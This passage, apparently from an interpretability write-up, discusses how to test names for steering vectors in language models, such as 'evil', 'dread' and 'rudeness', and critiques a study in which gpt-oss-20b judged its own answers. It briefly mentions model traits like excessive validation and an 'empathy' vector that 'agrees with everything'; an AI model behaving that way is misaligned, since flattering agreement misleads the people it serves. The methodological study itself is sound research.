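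Several trait names, including "premature reassurance", "excessive validation" and "over-pathologizing", also describe behavior that is undesirable by definition. A model trained to be helpful should therefore score low on these traits if the judge follows their descriptions. The same descriptions shaped the prompts that produced the vectors, and blinding the psychologist to the steering results couldn't remove this shared source.

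gpt-oss-20b was both the LLM judge and one of the two audited models, so it scored its own answers. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they relied on one expert and made no comparisons with random vectors. To test the names, they could show psychologists unlabeled answers from the steered models and ask what the clinician is doing. If the psychologists described answers from the "empathy" vector as "agrees with everything", that would reveal a problem with the name that the desirability ratings could not.

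### Predictions for "evil", "dread" and "rudeness"

The same approach can test whether "evil" describes the vector better than rival names such as "dread". The hypothetical table below shows how far along the direction each kind of text should lie under three possible names, compared with an ordinary helpful answer.

| Kind of text (hypothetical test) | If the direction is "evil" | If it is "dread" | If it is "rudeness" |
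|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, plainly worded advice on cheating a relative out of money | Far | Near | Near |
| A bleak but harmless reflection on an empty universe | Near | Far | Near |
| Sound, useful advice full of insults | Near | Near | Far |
| A villain's gloomy, insulting threat | Far | Far | Far |

The villain's threat resembles the examples researchers often use to find an "evil" vector, but it can't help them choose between "evil" and "dread" because both labels predict a high projection. Suppose a text has a high projection 80% of the time when a label predicts one, and 10% of the time when the label doesn't. A high projection for the friendly fraud advice, which "evil" predicts and "dread" doesn't, then favors "evil" by 8 to 1.

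The researcher can scale the projections so that an ordinary helpful answer scores 0 and the villain's threat scores 1. If the fraud advice then scores 0.8 and the bleak text and the insulting text each score 0.1, the researcher can keep the name "evil". If the bleak text scores 0.8 and the other two score 0.1, "dread" is the better name, and if only the insulting text scores 0.8, "rudeness" is better.

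Mixed results are at least as likely. Scores of 0.5 for both fraud and bleakness and 0.1 for insults would suggest that the vector combines malice and dread, so either name alone would be misleading. If all three texts scored 0.6, "unpleasantness" might be the best description. If all three scored 0.1, none of the names would explain why the villain's threat scored 1. The researcher would then need to test another label, such as "theatrical", by adding a row for cheerful, theatrical text.

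Like the "dreadful but not evil" test, these comparisons are fair only if the texts are equally strong examples of their kind. So several people should write mild and strong versions of each text, and blinded readers should check that the fraud advice isn't gloomy or rude.

Each name also implies a different steering effect. Adding an "evil" direction should increase harmful advice, while a "dread" direction should make answers bleaker and a "rudeness" direction should add insults. The researcher should score every steered answer for all three, whichever name the vector started with. If the projections best fit "dread" but steering mainly produces harmful advice, the vector needs one name when it is used for detection and another when it is used for steering.
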